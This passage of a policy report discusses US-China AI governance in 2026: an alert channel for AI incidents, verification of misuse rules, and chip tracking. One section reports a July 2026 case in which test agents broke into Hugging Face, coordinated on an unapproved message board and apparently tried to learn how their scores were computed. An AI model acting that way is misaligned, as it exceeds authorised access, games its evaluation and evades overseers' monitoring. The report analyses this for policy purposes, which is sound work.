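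Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation. The case was still in the courts when the Center for American Progress described it that summer.

Anthropic's position faces a reasonable democratic objection. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a supplier that can set terms for the government could use that power to block a policy most people support. But the government went beyond ending the contract and buying from someone else. It used a security power to punish Anthropic for the terms the company wanted, which may discourage other companies from asking for limits.

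The dispute matters mainly for rules on how states themselves use AI. If the United States and China agreed to keep humans in control of attacks, a company's terms of use could be an extra check on whether American forces complied. The Pentagon wanted to remove such checks, and a Chinese company would have even more trouble imposing them on its own government.

### Proposals for common rules

In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, who had both worked on AI in the Biden White House, proposed a "grand bargain" between the government and the AI industry. The government would help companies get electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies. The companies would help with national defence and with managing AI's risks.

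Each side has something the other needs. But a company that gives the government early access and computing power wants to know that officials will not change the terms after the next alarming report. Lutnick gave no such assurance in his letter. The Pentagon, in turn, could not be sure that its suppliers would accept a use that became important in a war. A statute could give both sides more certainty than private letters. Anthropic said on the day of the withdrawal that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided the process was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

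On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. They may sincerely fear what their own products could do, but shared rules would also make their competitors pay for careful testing. After the June dispute, Anthropic had suggested that its arrangements with the US government might become a starting point for global coordination.

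Other technology leaders disagree. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights. He said it would also leave the best AI to a few large companies and hostile governments. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. That year Nvidia's Jensen Huang accused Amodei of believing AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied.

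Zuckerberg's point about theft is a good argument for better security but a less convincing one for publishing a dangerous model, since most criminals lack the skill to steal weights. Meta and Nvidia also have commercial interests. Meta has used open models to weaken competitors that charge for access, and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone.

Critics also say that strict safety rules protect rich companies from newcomers. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to shape the rules in its own favour, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. Strict rules can protect large companies because a fixed cost takes a bigger share of a small company's revenue. If testing and securing a new model cost $20 million, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with yearly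 sales of $20 billion, but 20 percent for a start-up with sales of $100 million.

Secret rules increase the advantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the administration's framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out. Early access could add to the problem, because a bank or software company that officials accept as a trusted partner can repair its systems weeks before a smaller competitor can.

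The accusation fits Anthropic's experience in 2026 less well. Government intervention took away its best products for almost three weeks and left it with new obligations that its competitors did not yet have. A misuse rule can also spare most small companies if it applies only to models that exceed a threshold of dangerous ability, and governments could pay for the tests. But a small developer with a very capable open model would still face the full burden, and several of China's most successful AI companies roughly fit that description.

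### How Beijing directs its companies

The Chinese government has more ways to control companies than Washington does. It approves public AI services before launch, and a 2017 law requires organisations to help the intelligence services when asked. Most large companies have Party committees. State investors also hold small stakes with special rights in some of them, such as a 1 percent share in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary that comes with a board seat. Many Americans go further and assume that a Chinese company does whatever the Communist Party tells it to, so that Beijing could carry out a misuse rule simply by giving an order.

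Chinese regulators can act suddenly. In November 2020 they stopped a share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have been the largest in history at the time. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised regulators in a speech the month before. When the taxi-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York in 2021, regulators removed its app from Chinese app stores within days, and a year later they fined it about $1.2 billion.

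But Didi had gone ahead with the sale although regulators had urged it to wait. It misjudged how they would react, so it can hardly have been simply following orders. Officials often state a preference, leave companies to guess how firm it is, and punish them afterwards.

Companies also influence the rules. In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules that would have required developers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. After companies and scholars objected, the final version asked developers only to take effective measures to improve it. Chinese AI companies have some bargaining power because officials want them to succeed against American ones. Technical limits can also override political preferences, as when DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's chips after failing with Huawei's.

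The dispute most relevant to Mythos began in November 2021, when an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business discovered a severe weakness in Log4j, a tool used in millions of computer systems. Alibaba reported it to the American non-profit foundation that maintains Log4j, as security specialists anywhere normally would. But it did not promptly tell China's industry ministry, which suspended it from an information-sharing partnership for six months.

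Alibaba behaved much as a Glasswing partner is supposed to, and its own government penalised it. Chinese engineers have shown that they are willing to report dangerous flaws to foreign companies, but if the two countries wanted their companies to warn each other, Beijing would have to let such reports go abroad without passing through the state first.

Beijing can probably take a product off its own market faster than Washington can, and with less risk that a court will interfere. It may have more trouble getting companies to report their own failures, because managers who expect punishment have a reason to hide them. American companies may now have a similar worry, because the June withdrawal began after Amazon's findings reached the White House. The next company to discover a jailbreak may hesitate to tell anyone in government.

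## The 2026 US-China dialogue and AI incident alert channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two governments discussed AI at four meetings between May and November, and their accounts agree about the channel but differ on other points. A government usually cannot send a warning until one of its companies reports a problem, and American companies have had a reason to hesitate to report one since the Fable 5 withdrawal.

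| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI from non-state actors | A protocol, announced by Bessent in May | No protocol; in September, a general wish to prevent misuse together |
| Regular dialogue on AI | Agreed, with another exchange "by November 2026" | Agreed, with another exchange "in November 2026" |
| Alert channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
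| Testing of models before release | An exchange of methods expected | Not mentioned |
| Military decisions | Humans must take part, according to Bessent | Not mentioned; AI in general must stay under human control |

### Beijing in May and New York in September

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. Bessent announced that the two countries would work on a protocol to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, which could become the kind of misuse rule that requires little sacrifice from either side. China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He made the statement on 19 May and did not mention a protocol. The two governments did not sign anything on AI.

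Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion", according to Fudan University's account of the visit.

The first session took four months to arrange. In July, after Trump said that he and Xi would discuss AI, China's foreign ministry repeated that it was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*, 2026). Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had held no official talks for more than two years, since Geneva in May 2024.

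The session took place on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Bessent and Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

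The Americans had apparently hoped for more. Stanciuc cites a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that they planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask AI companies in both countries to share information about threats. This sharing would help against criminals who use both countries' models, but the two governments did not mention it in what they later announced.

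China's account of the day is mainly about trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end and leaves out the American proposal.

Trade officials led both delegations, whereas diplomats and national security staff had led the Geneva talks. Bessent and He deal directly with their presidents and meet often on other business, so the AI talks are less likely to lapse through neglect. But none of the four delegation leaders specializes in testing AI models, and a quarrel over tariffs could now disrupt the AI talks too. Teams of less senior officials continued the discussions on the Monday and may have included specialists.

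### The Washington agreement

Xi arrived in Washington three days after the New York session. Before their meeting on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI as it was, but according to the Chinese account of the 90-minute meeting, both men supported cooperation. Xi said the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and Trump said they should maintain their dialogue. Stan (2026) notes in *‘Always under human control’* that the White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so the only official record of Trump's remarks at that point was Chinese.

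The White House announced the results on the Friday evening in a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council followed on Saturday. The two texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost sentence for sentence. According to both, the two countries have a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, will hold another exchange in or by November, and will establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Both governments call the November exchange the "next" one, so they seem to count New York as the first.

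According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it "AI", as did Xi at the leaders' next meeting. The name doesn't affect safety, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution when one government announces what both have agreed.

Neither text defines an incident or obliges anyone to send an alert. Stan (2026) points out the missing definition in the American text in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, ruled out anything much more ambitious, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

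CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. A few days later, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the exchanges, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

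### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. Each country would use it to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He described the channel as one the two sides had yet to establish.

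He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. The Chinese texts mention only risks and benefits in general. Exchanging testing methods would be close to what Sheehan calls AI safety in parallel and would not require either country to test anything.

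Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote access to chips took effect. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that they held hands and hugged briefly but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention the alert channel.

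It is unclear whether officials held the exchange promised for November. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor reports of Bessent's later remarks mention a separate meeting between officials. Bessent had said that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation there as the exchange. Trump has also spoken of "minimum guardrails", but said the two countries had not defined them.

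The two presidents' fourth meeting of the year is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that they are expected to settle tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce there, and lists no AI items for the meeting. A wider agreement on AI is unlikely at the summit because the United States is the host and has asked the G20 not to govern the technology.

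### Humans in military decisions

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the September talks, Asia Society called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

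China's account of Shenzhen does not confirm the new understanding. Xi's call for AI to stay under human control is compatible with it but could equally apply to civilian AI such as chatbots. Beijing's silence may not be a denial, since Xinhua also left out the American proposal for alerts in September, and China accepted it within a week. But for now the understanding rests on Bessent's word. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

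Bessent also described its scope in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The broader wording would probably forbid the radar-guided guns that both navies already have as a warship's last defence against missiles. These guns can fire automatically because the crew may have only seconds to react. The narrower wording leaves each government to decide which actions count as major.

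Both countries could accept the narrower version without changing much. Since 2012, a Pentagon directive has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, without requiring a person to approve each shot. In a 2022 paper for talks at the United Nations, China called some autonomous weapons unacceptable, but defined them as systems that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started, which hardly any army would want.

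Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That is true of a promise not to let a computer start a war, since neither government wants one to. But a promise covering individual strikes would affect competition, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can choose its own target will keep working when one that needs permission will not. An army that kept such a promise while its enemy broke it could lose battles, as in the second table of the two-country game. In the same interview, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

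### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

An incident from July 2026 gives some idea of what the channel would have to handle. While OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, some of them broke into Hugging Face, the platform on which developers share models and data. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

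Nobody ordered the attack, so it was an accident rather than misuse. It still mattered to China because Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face. An intruder who could change files there might hide malicious code in a Chinese model that people download worldwide.

The table lists the steps that would have led from the break-in to a Chinese response if the channel had already existed in July, with everything the two governments have published about each step.

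| Step | What the governments have published |
|---|---|
| Someone notices the break-in and traces it to OpenAI | Nothing |
| OpenAI tells the US government | Nothing |
| Officials decide whether to alert China | The incident must be "serious" |
| Officials decide what to tell and what to withhold | Nothing |
| Washington sends the alert | "Promptly" |
| Beijing responds | Nothing |

Hugging Face might be the first to notice strange activity on its servers, but it might not know who was responsible. OpenAI could recognise its own agents if it was watching them closely enough. Until the two companies compared notes, investigators would have to guess, and a foreign intelligence service would be an obvious suspect.

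OpenAI would then have had to tell the government. Since January 2026, a California law has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Its definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so OpenAI might have argued that the break-in did not qualify. The reports also go to a state emergency office, which has no part in talks with China. The company could also have gone to the federal testing office, CAISSI, with which it has a voluntary agreement. Either way, its lawyers would have wanted to check every word of the report. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable.

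China has a faster rule for cyber incidents in general. Since November 2025, most companies that run computer networks there have had four hours to report a serious one. It is less clear whether the rule would apply if a Chinese company's AI agents attacked a network abroad.

Neither government has said which office would decide whether an incident is serious enough for an alert. The US Treasury led the negotiations, CAISSI has the testers, and the National Security Agency runs the classified assessments. In Beijing, the candidates might be He Lifeng's staff, the foreign ministry and the internet regulator.

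Deciding whether an incident qualifies could be difficult. Under the standard Bessent proposed in New York, an incident had to be a national security event, and officials might have decided that an attack on a private company was not one. The International Health Regulations set a more precise test for public health. A country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of finding that an outbreak meets two of four conditions: it could seriously harm public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, and it could lead to limits on travel or trade. Under a similar test for AI, the break-in would probably have qualified, because it was unexpected and Hugging Face has users in most countries.

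American officials would want the alert to include enough information to prevent a misunderstanding. They could explain that a company's test had gone wrong and that no government agency had ordered the attack, and state when it began and whether it was over. They could also list the internet addresses the agents had used, so that Chinese companies could check their own records for them. They would probably withhold the name and abilities of an unreleased model, any unpatched software flaws, and how OpenAI monitors its agents, because such details would help a rival judge how far ahead OpenAI was or help someone repeat the attack.

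An alert sent within a day also could not have explained why the agents did it, which METR did not report until August. Waiting for a full explanation would make a warning too late to be useful, but a government that sent an early guess might have to correct it, and the other side could take the correction for a lie.

Beijing could have used an early warning to tell Chinese developers to check their files on Hugging Face and replace their passwords, and to ask its own companies whether their agents had ever behaved in the same way. It could also have given the technical details to its intelligence services or published the alert to embarrass Washington. Nothing in the published terms requires the receiving government to reply or to keep an alert secret.

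The United States and Russia settled more of these details for a set of cyber channels in 2013. They named the officials who would speak by phone, one at the White House and one at Russia's Security Council, and agreed to exchange technical data on malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory. The Obama administration used one of the channels in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interfering in the presidential election. The Russian campaign was already well under way by then, so better procedures alone would not make an alert channel effective.

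### Using the channel against misuse

The channel could also help against criminals. Suppose Anthropic discovers that a terrorist group has been asking Claude for help with a pathogen, a few harmless-looking questions at a time. The company bans the accounts, but the group may continue with a Chinese model. If Washington alerted Beijing, Chinese companies could look for similar questions. Neither country would fall behind by helping, and the information would be useful even if the other government rarely shared any in return.

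Bessent's description does not clearly cover this case. An incident "involving its models" might mean that Claude had done harm, or only that someone had tried to use it for harm. The description would probably not cover a group that had downloaded an open-weight model, because the developer would not know how the group was using it.

State hacking is a worse fit for the channel. The hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 was serious and involved an American model, but Washington believed Beijing was behind it. Washington would hardly have used the channel to warn Beijing about the campaign, though it might have used it to complain.

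### How much an alert would be worth

The channel would probably be most useful if an accident looked like an attack. CISS, the Tsinghua University centre for security studies, warns that, given current distrust, each country could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If agents in a Chinese company's test had broken into Hugging Face, many in Washington would have assumed the Chinese state was responsible.

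An alert could correct that assumption only if the Americans believed it, and a government that had ordered a hack could falsely claim that its agents had got out of control. Suppose American investigators trace 100 serious AI intrusions to China, of which 10 are accidents and 90 are deliberate. Beijing sends alerts for 8 of the accidents and for 9 of the deliberate attacks, which it falsely describes as accidents. Washington receives 17 alerts, of which 8 are true, so an alert raises the chance that an intrusion was an accident from 10 percent to 47 percent. That might lead officials to wait for more evidence before retaliating.

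If Beijing instead lied about half of the deliberate attacks, Washington would receive 53 alerts, of which the same 8 would be true. The chance that a reported incident was really an accident would be only 15 percent, so officials would have little reason to change their minds. These numbers are invented, but they show why a record of honest alerts matters. Each government could build one by reporting small incidents that the other can check.

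The channel could also make some accidents more dangerous. In the more honest version of the example, 83 of the 100 intrusions come without an alert, and only 2 of those are accidents, so officials would naturally take silence as a sign of an attack. But the Chinese government might be silent only because a company hadn't noticed what its agents were doing or was afraid to report it.

Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need to establish a habit of talking before their first AI crisis. Calls between military leaders have helped before. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, whom he had known for years, to say that none was coming. He called again after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

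Experts who spoke before the September meetings mostly wanted a modest start of this kind. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that both governments wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, expected limited results but thought a channel for sharing observations about AI incidents would be an important starting point. In September, OpenAI asked governments and critical infrastructure operators to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In the same article, however, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they placed on AI in their competition made it very difficult to "take aggressive action together".

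### Calls that nobody answers

Military hotlines between the two countries have often failed when Washington needed them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence ministers, but Beijing refused. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

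These failures probably had political causes. Chinese officials have tended to think that crisis hotlines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, and refusing a call is a way to protest. They may also be reluctant to speak before senior leaders have decided on a position. Beijing has less reason to refuse an AI alert, which would often contain information it wanted. But it might not answer a question about an attack it was being blamed for, and Washington might not either.

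Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent forum to accompany the channel. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. The maritime talks have survived for more than a quarter of a century, although China cancelled them in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, and did not resume them until April 2024.

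An AI channel could lapse in the same way during a dispute over Taiwan or chips, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. The governments could reduce this risk by having technical staff run the channel and routinely exchange messages, as the Moscow hotline's operators did in their regular tests. To cut contact, Beijing would then have to order its staff to stop replying, which would be more conspicuous than declining a single call. The September agreement does not provide for such tests, and neither government has said who would answer an alert.

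## How compliance with a misuse rule could be checked

If Washington hears nothing on the AI alert channel, it cannot tell whether China has had no serious incidents or has chosen not to report them. Other misuse rules would also require each side to check whether the other is complying. How hard this is depends on what outsiders can see and which secrets a closer inspection would expose.

| Commitment | What outsiders can see | Who could look more closely | Secrets at risk |
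|---|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for help with biological weapons before release | How a model answers once it is on sale | Government testers or auditors with early access | Test questions, weights, abilities of unreleased models |
| Keep the most capable weights from non-state actors | Whether a company has published its weights | Security inspectors, employees | How a company guards its weights, and where the defences are weak |
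| Report serious incidents | Attacks with foreign victims | Victims, security companies, employees | Unrepaired software flaws, ways of monitoring AI agents |

### Tests for help with biological weapons

Researchers in either country can send test requests to models on sale, but this check has limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes three. The check misses models that a company uses only internally. A dishonest company might also recognise the tester and give safer answers. And a refusal does not show whether the company tested the model before releasing it.

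To check a company's compliance with a misuse rule, an outsider would need access to its model before release. The company would not want to hand over the model's weights, and the tester would not want to hand over the test questions, because the company could train the model to pass. Confidential computing, a security feature of some AI chips, could keep both secret. Each side loads its encrypted material into the same computer, which decrypts it only for a program that both sides have read in advance. The program runs the test, reveals a short result such as "pass" or "fail", and signs the result to prove where it came from.

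Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this method with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, and China would have to trust a security feature that an American company designed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that the feature does not yet work across many chips at once, which a frontier model would require.

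A simpler option is to share test methods but not results. The two governments could agree on which abilities to test, how many attempts to allow and whether to remove a model's safeguards first. Each would then test its own companies' models with its own questions. To compare the difficulty of their tests, both could run them on the same open-weight model, which anyone can examine. They could start now, but each would have to take the other's word that it had tested its new models and held back any that failed.

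Outside auditors could reduce the need for trust. An auditor acceptable to both governments could read a company's test records, confirm that the tests came before the release and repeat a few of them. The company might show the auditor a safer model than the one it sells. A digital fingerprint of the tested file would reveal the switch, provided the auditor could compare it with the file on the company's servers, both at first and after each update. Ordinary audits need no new technology, but the strictest kind that Ansari describes, with surprise visits and laboratory checks on hardware, is not yet feasible.

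### Protecting weights

Everyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights, but a theft may leave no trace. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a way to monitor AI training but concedes that people can copy finished weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Inspectors would therefore have to check a company's defences before a theft.

Inspectors who checked how well a company protects its model weights would also learn how to get past its defences. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest that countries agree on general standards for protecting weights and keep each company's own arrangements secret. They also propose research into how a third party could confirm that a company meets the standards without getting access to the weights.

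Criminals can also do harm without the weights, by using a model over the internet. Many companies already filter for forbidden requests, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using such filters to detect banned AI research. Adding a subject to the filter would be fairly easy, but proving to outside inspectors that the filter covered everything the model did would be much harder. A rule against help with weapons would have the same problem, and inspectors who read customers' requests to check compliance would see a great deal of private and commercial information.

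### Incidents and whistleblowers

A government can check compliance by comparing the alerts it receives from the other government with what it learns from victims and security companies. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company and Washington sent no alert, Beijing might still find out from the company. But this comparison would not reveal an incident that stayed inside an American laboratory.

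China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Chan, at a Brookings event in October 2026, proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, including discussion of already public incidents. Each side could then check the other's account against the public record. Bucknall and colleagues also recommend a common definition of an incident, since neither side can show that the other failed to report one until both agree on what counts as one.

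Whistleblowers, employees who report wrongdoing, could help check compliance with all three commitments. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the methods closest to being ready, because they need no new technology. Such programmes can work well inside one country. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes an American programme that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties in financial cases. It paid a total of $83 million to three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch.

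An engineer in either country who reported a state project to the rival government would risk prison. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors interview staff regularly, so that a government could not stop employees from making contact. Even then, a small and loyal team could keep a secret. Whistleblowers are more likely to reveal that a company is deceiving its own government than that the government is cheating.

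### What a capability limit would need

These checks cover products, records and people. To check a limit on training, inspectors would also have to establish that nobody in either country had carried out a forbidden training run.

Shavit proposes a way to confirm what a training run was without seeing the model:

1. Each chip's built-in software occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory.
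2. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at different stages.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and collect their fingerprints.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats short stretches of the training from the developer's record and checks that the results match the fingerprints. Inspectors learn whether they match, but do not see the weights or the data.

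Random checks can be effective even if inspectors examine few chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 2,000 of them, or 2 percent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 150 at random, the chance that they miss all 2,000 is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 percent.

Inspectors could also use the records to check compliance with some misuse rules, such as a requirement that developers leave dangerous biology out of the training data. But Baker and colleagues warn that such methods may miss a small addition at the end of a model's training, even if they can confirm facts about most of it. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power, so it could easily escape notice.

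Shavit's scheme is still a design with unsolved problems. A government could defeat it by tampering with the chips' software, forging a convincing record or using chips that inspectors did not know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a whole group of chips and the outside world, which avoids some of the difficulty of trusting the chips themselves. The record would give inspectors evidence of how the owner used the chips, but they would need another method to decide whether that use was allowed.

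Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most useful for treaties were the least developed. For example, leading chip companies might need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters that measure how much computation a chip has done, and it could take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Governments need not wait that long if they are willing to admit inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors inside data centres can often take the place of missing technology. Washington and Beijing would then have to let inspectors from the rival country or an international body into some of their most sensitive buildings.

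### Finding the chips

Inspectors can visit a data centre only if they know where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that hidden computing power would be the first part of a capability limit that inspectors could no longer check. They think inspectors could control known data centres, if necessary by cutting the power, and could track new chips because so few factories make them.

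Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI looked only for large data centres, and the ones it located hold just 15 percent of the chips. Satellite images can reliably reveal a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on about a fifth as many chips. As developers learn to train models with less computing power, a dangerous training run could fit into an ordinary-looking building.

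In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend that American export controls include a registry of each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location. They think similar methods could later help monitor international agreements. Officials could pick chips from the registry at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to an American embassy or trade office. Inspectors could also visit, but they would have to check that the equipment works, to guard against replicas like those in the Supermicro case. Prosecutors say one of the accused in that case also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

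Location checks, the timed signals that the Diffusion Rule would have encouraged, are less intrusive. A signal can travel at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, round trip, is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow response proves little, because the network may have caused the delay.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The method doesn't work while chips are in transit or in storage, and a capable attacker might falsify its results by taking control of a server or interfering with the network.

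The American chip industry disagrees about whether the technology for tracking chips is ready. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

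China would have reason to object if Washington or an American company controlled the location checks. Its regulators have already questioned Nvidia about suspected backdoors in the H20 chip. A treaty would probably need servers run jointly by both countries, and similar features in Huawei's chips.

Even a perfect registry would not stop most misuse, because a terrorist with a stolen or published model might need only a few chips. Baker and colleagues mainly study work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

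### Which research rivals can share

Some of these methods need more research, and rivals would be more likely to trust tools that they had developed together. Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which cooperation on AI safety could backfire:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help a rival catch up or get ahead.
- It could reveal other national secrets, such as weak points in a power grid.
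- It could give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in a shared tool.

They then use these risks to compare four areas of research. Verification methods and written protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents, seem easier to share than the other two. Verification research is mostly about confirming claims a developer has already made, so it is less likely to produce new abilities. A partner could still sabotage a shared tool, but developers could publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, though a country may try to shape them to favour its own companies.

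Bucknall and colleagues consider shared infrastructure and tests of AI models riskier. A shared computing centre could be used to train a dangerous model as easily as to study a safe one, and joint tests might give a rival access to unreleased models. They do not advise against all such work, since comparing tests for bias, for example, would reveal little of military value. They base their ranking on argument rather than experiments, but there is a precedent for the reasoning. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions, which were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

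Bessent expects the US-China dialogue to include testing methods, and MacCarthy and Schonander want them to be a central subject. The governments may therefore start with an area that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder to share.

### How a test can teach a dangerous ability

Testers want to know the most a model could do for a determined user, so they look for ways to improve its performance. A technique that works in a test can also work in a product. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers later put the same instruction into some of their models. If American testers explained to Chinese testers how to bring out a model's hidden hacking skills, they would also be explaining how to get a better hacking tool.

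A developer can also use a test's score as a training goal. If a test automatically checks whether a model has broken into a practice network, a developer could have a model make thousands of attempts and train it on the successful ones. The test questions may be dangerous too, because a good biology test has to cover the steps in making a weapon that most people can't get past.

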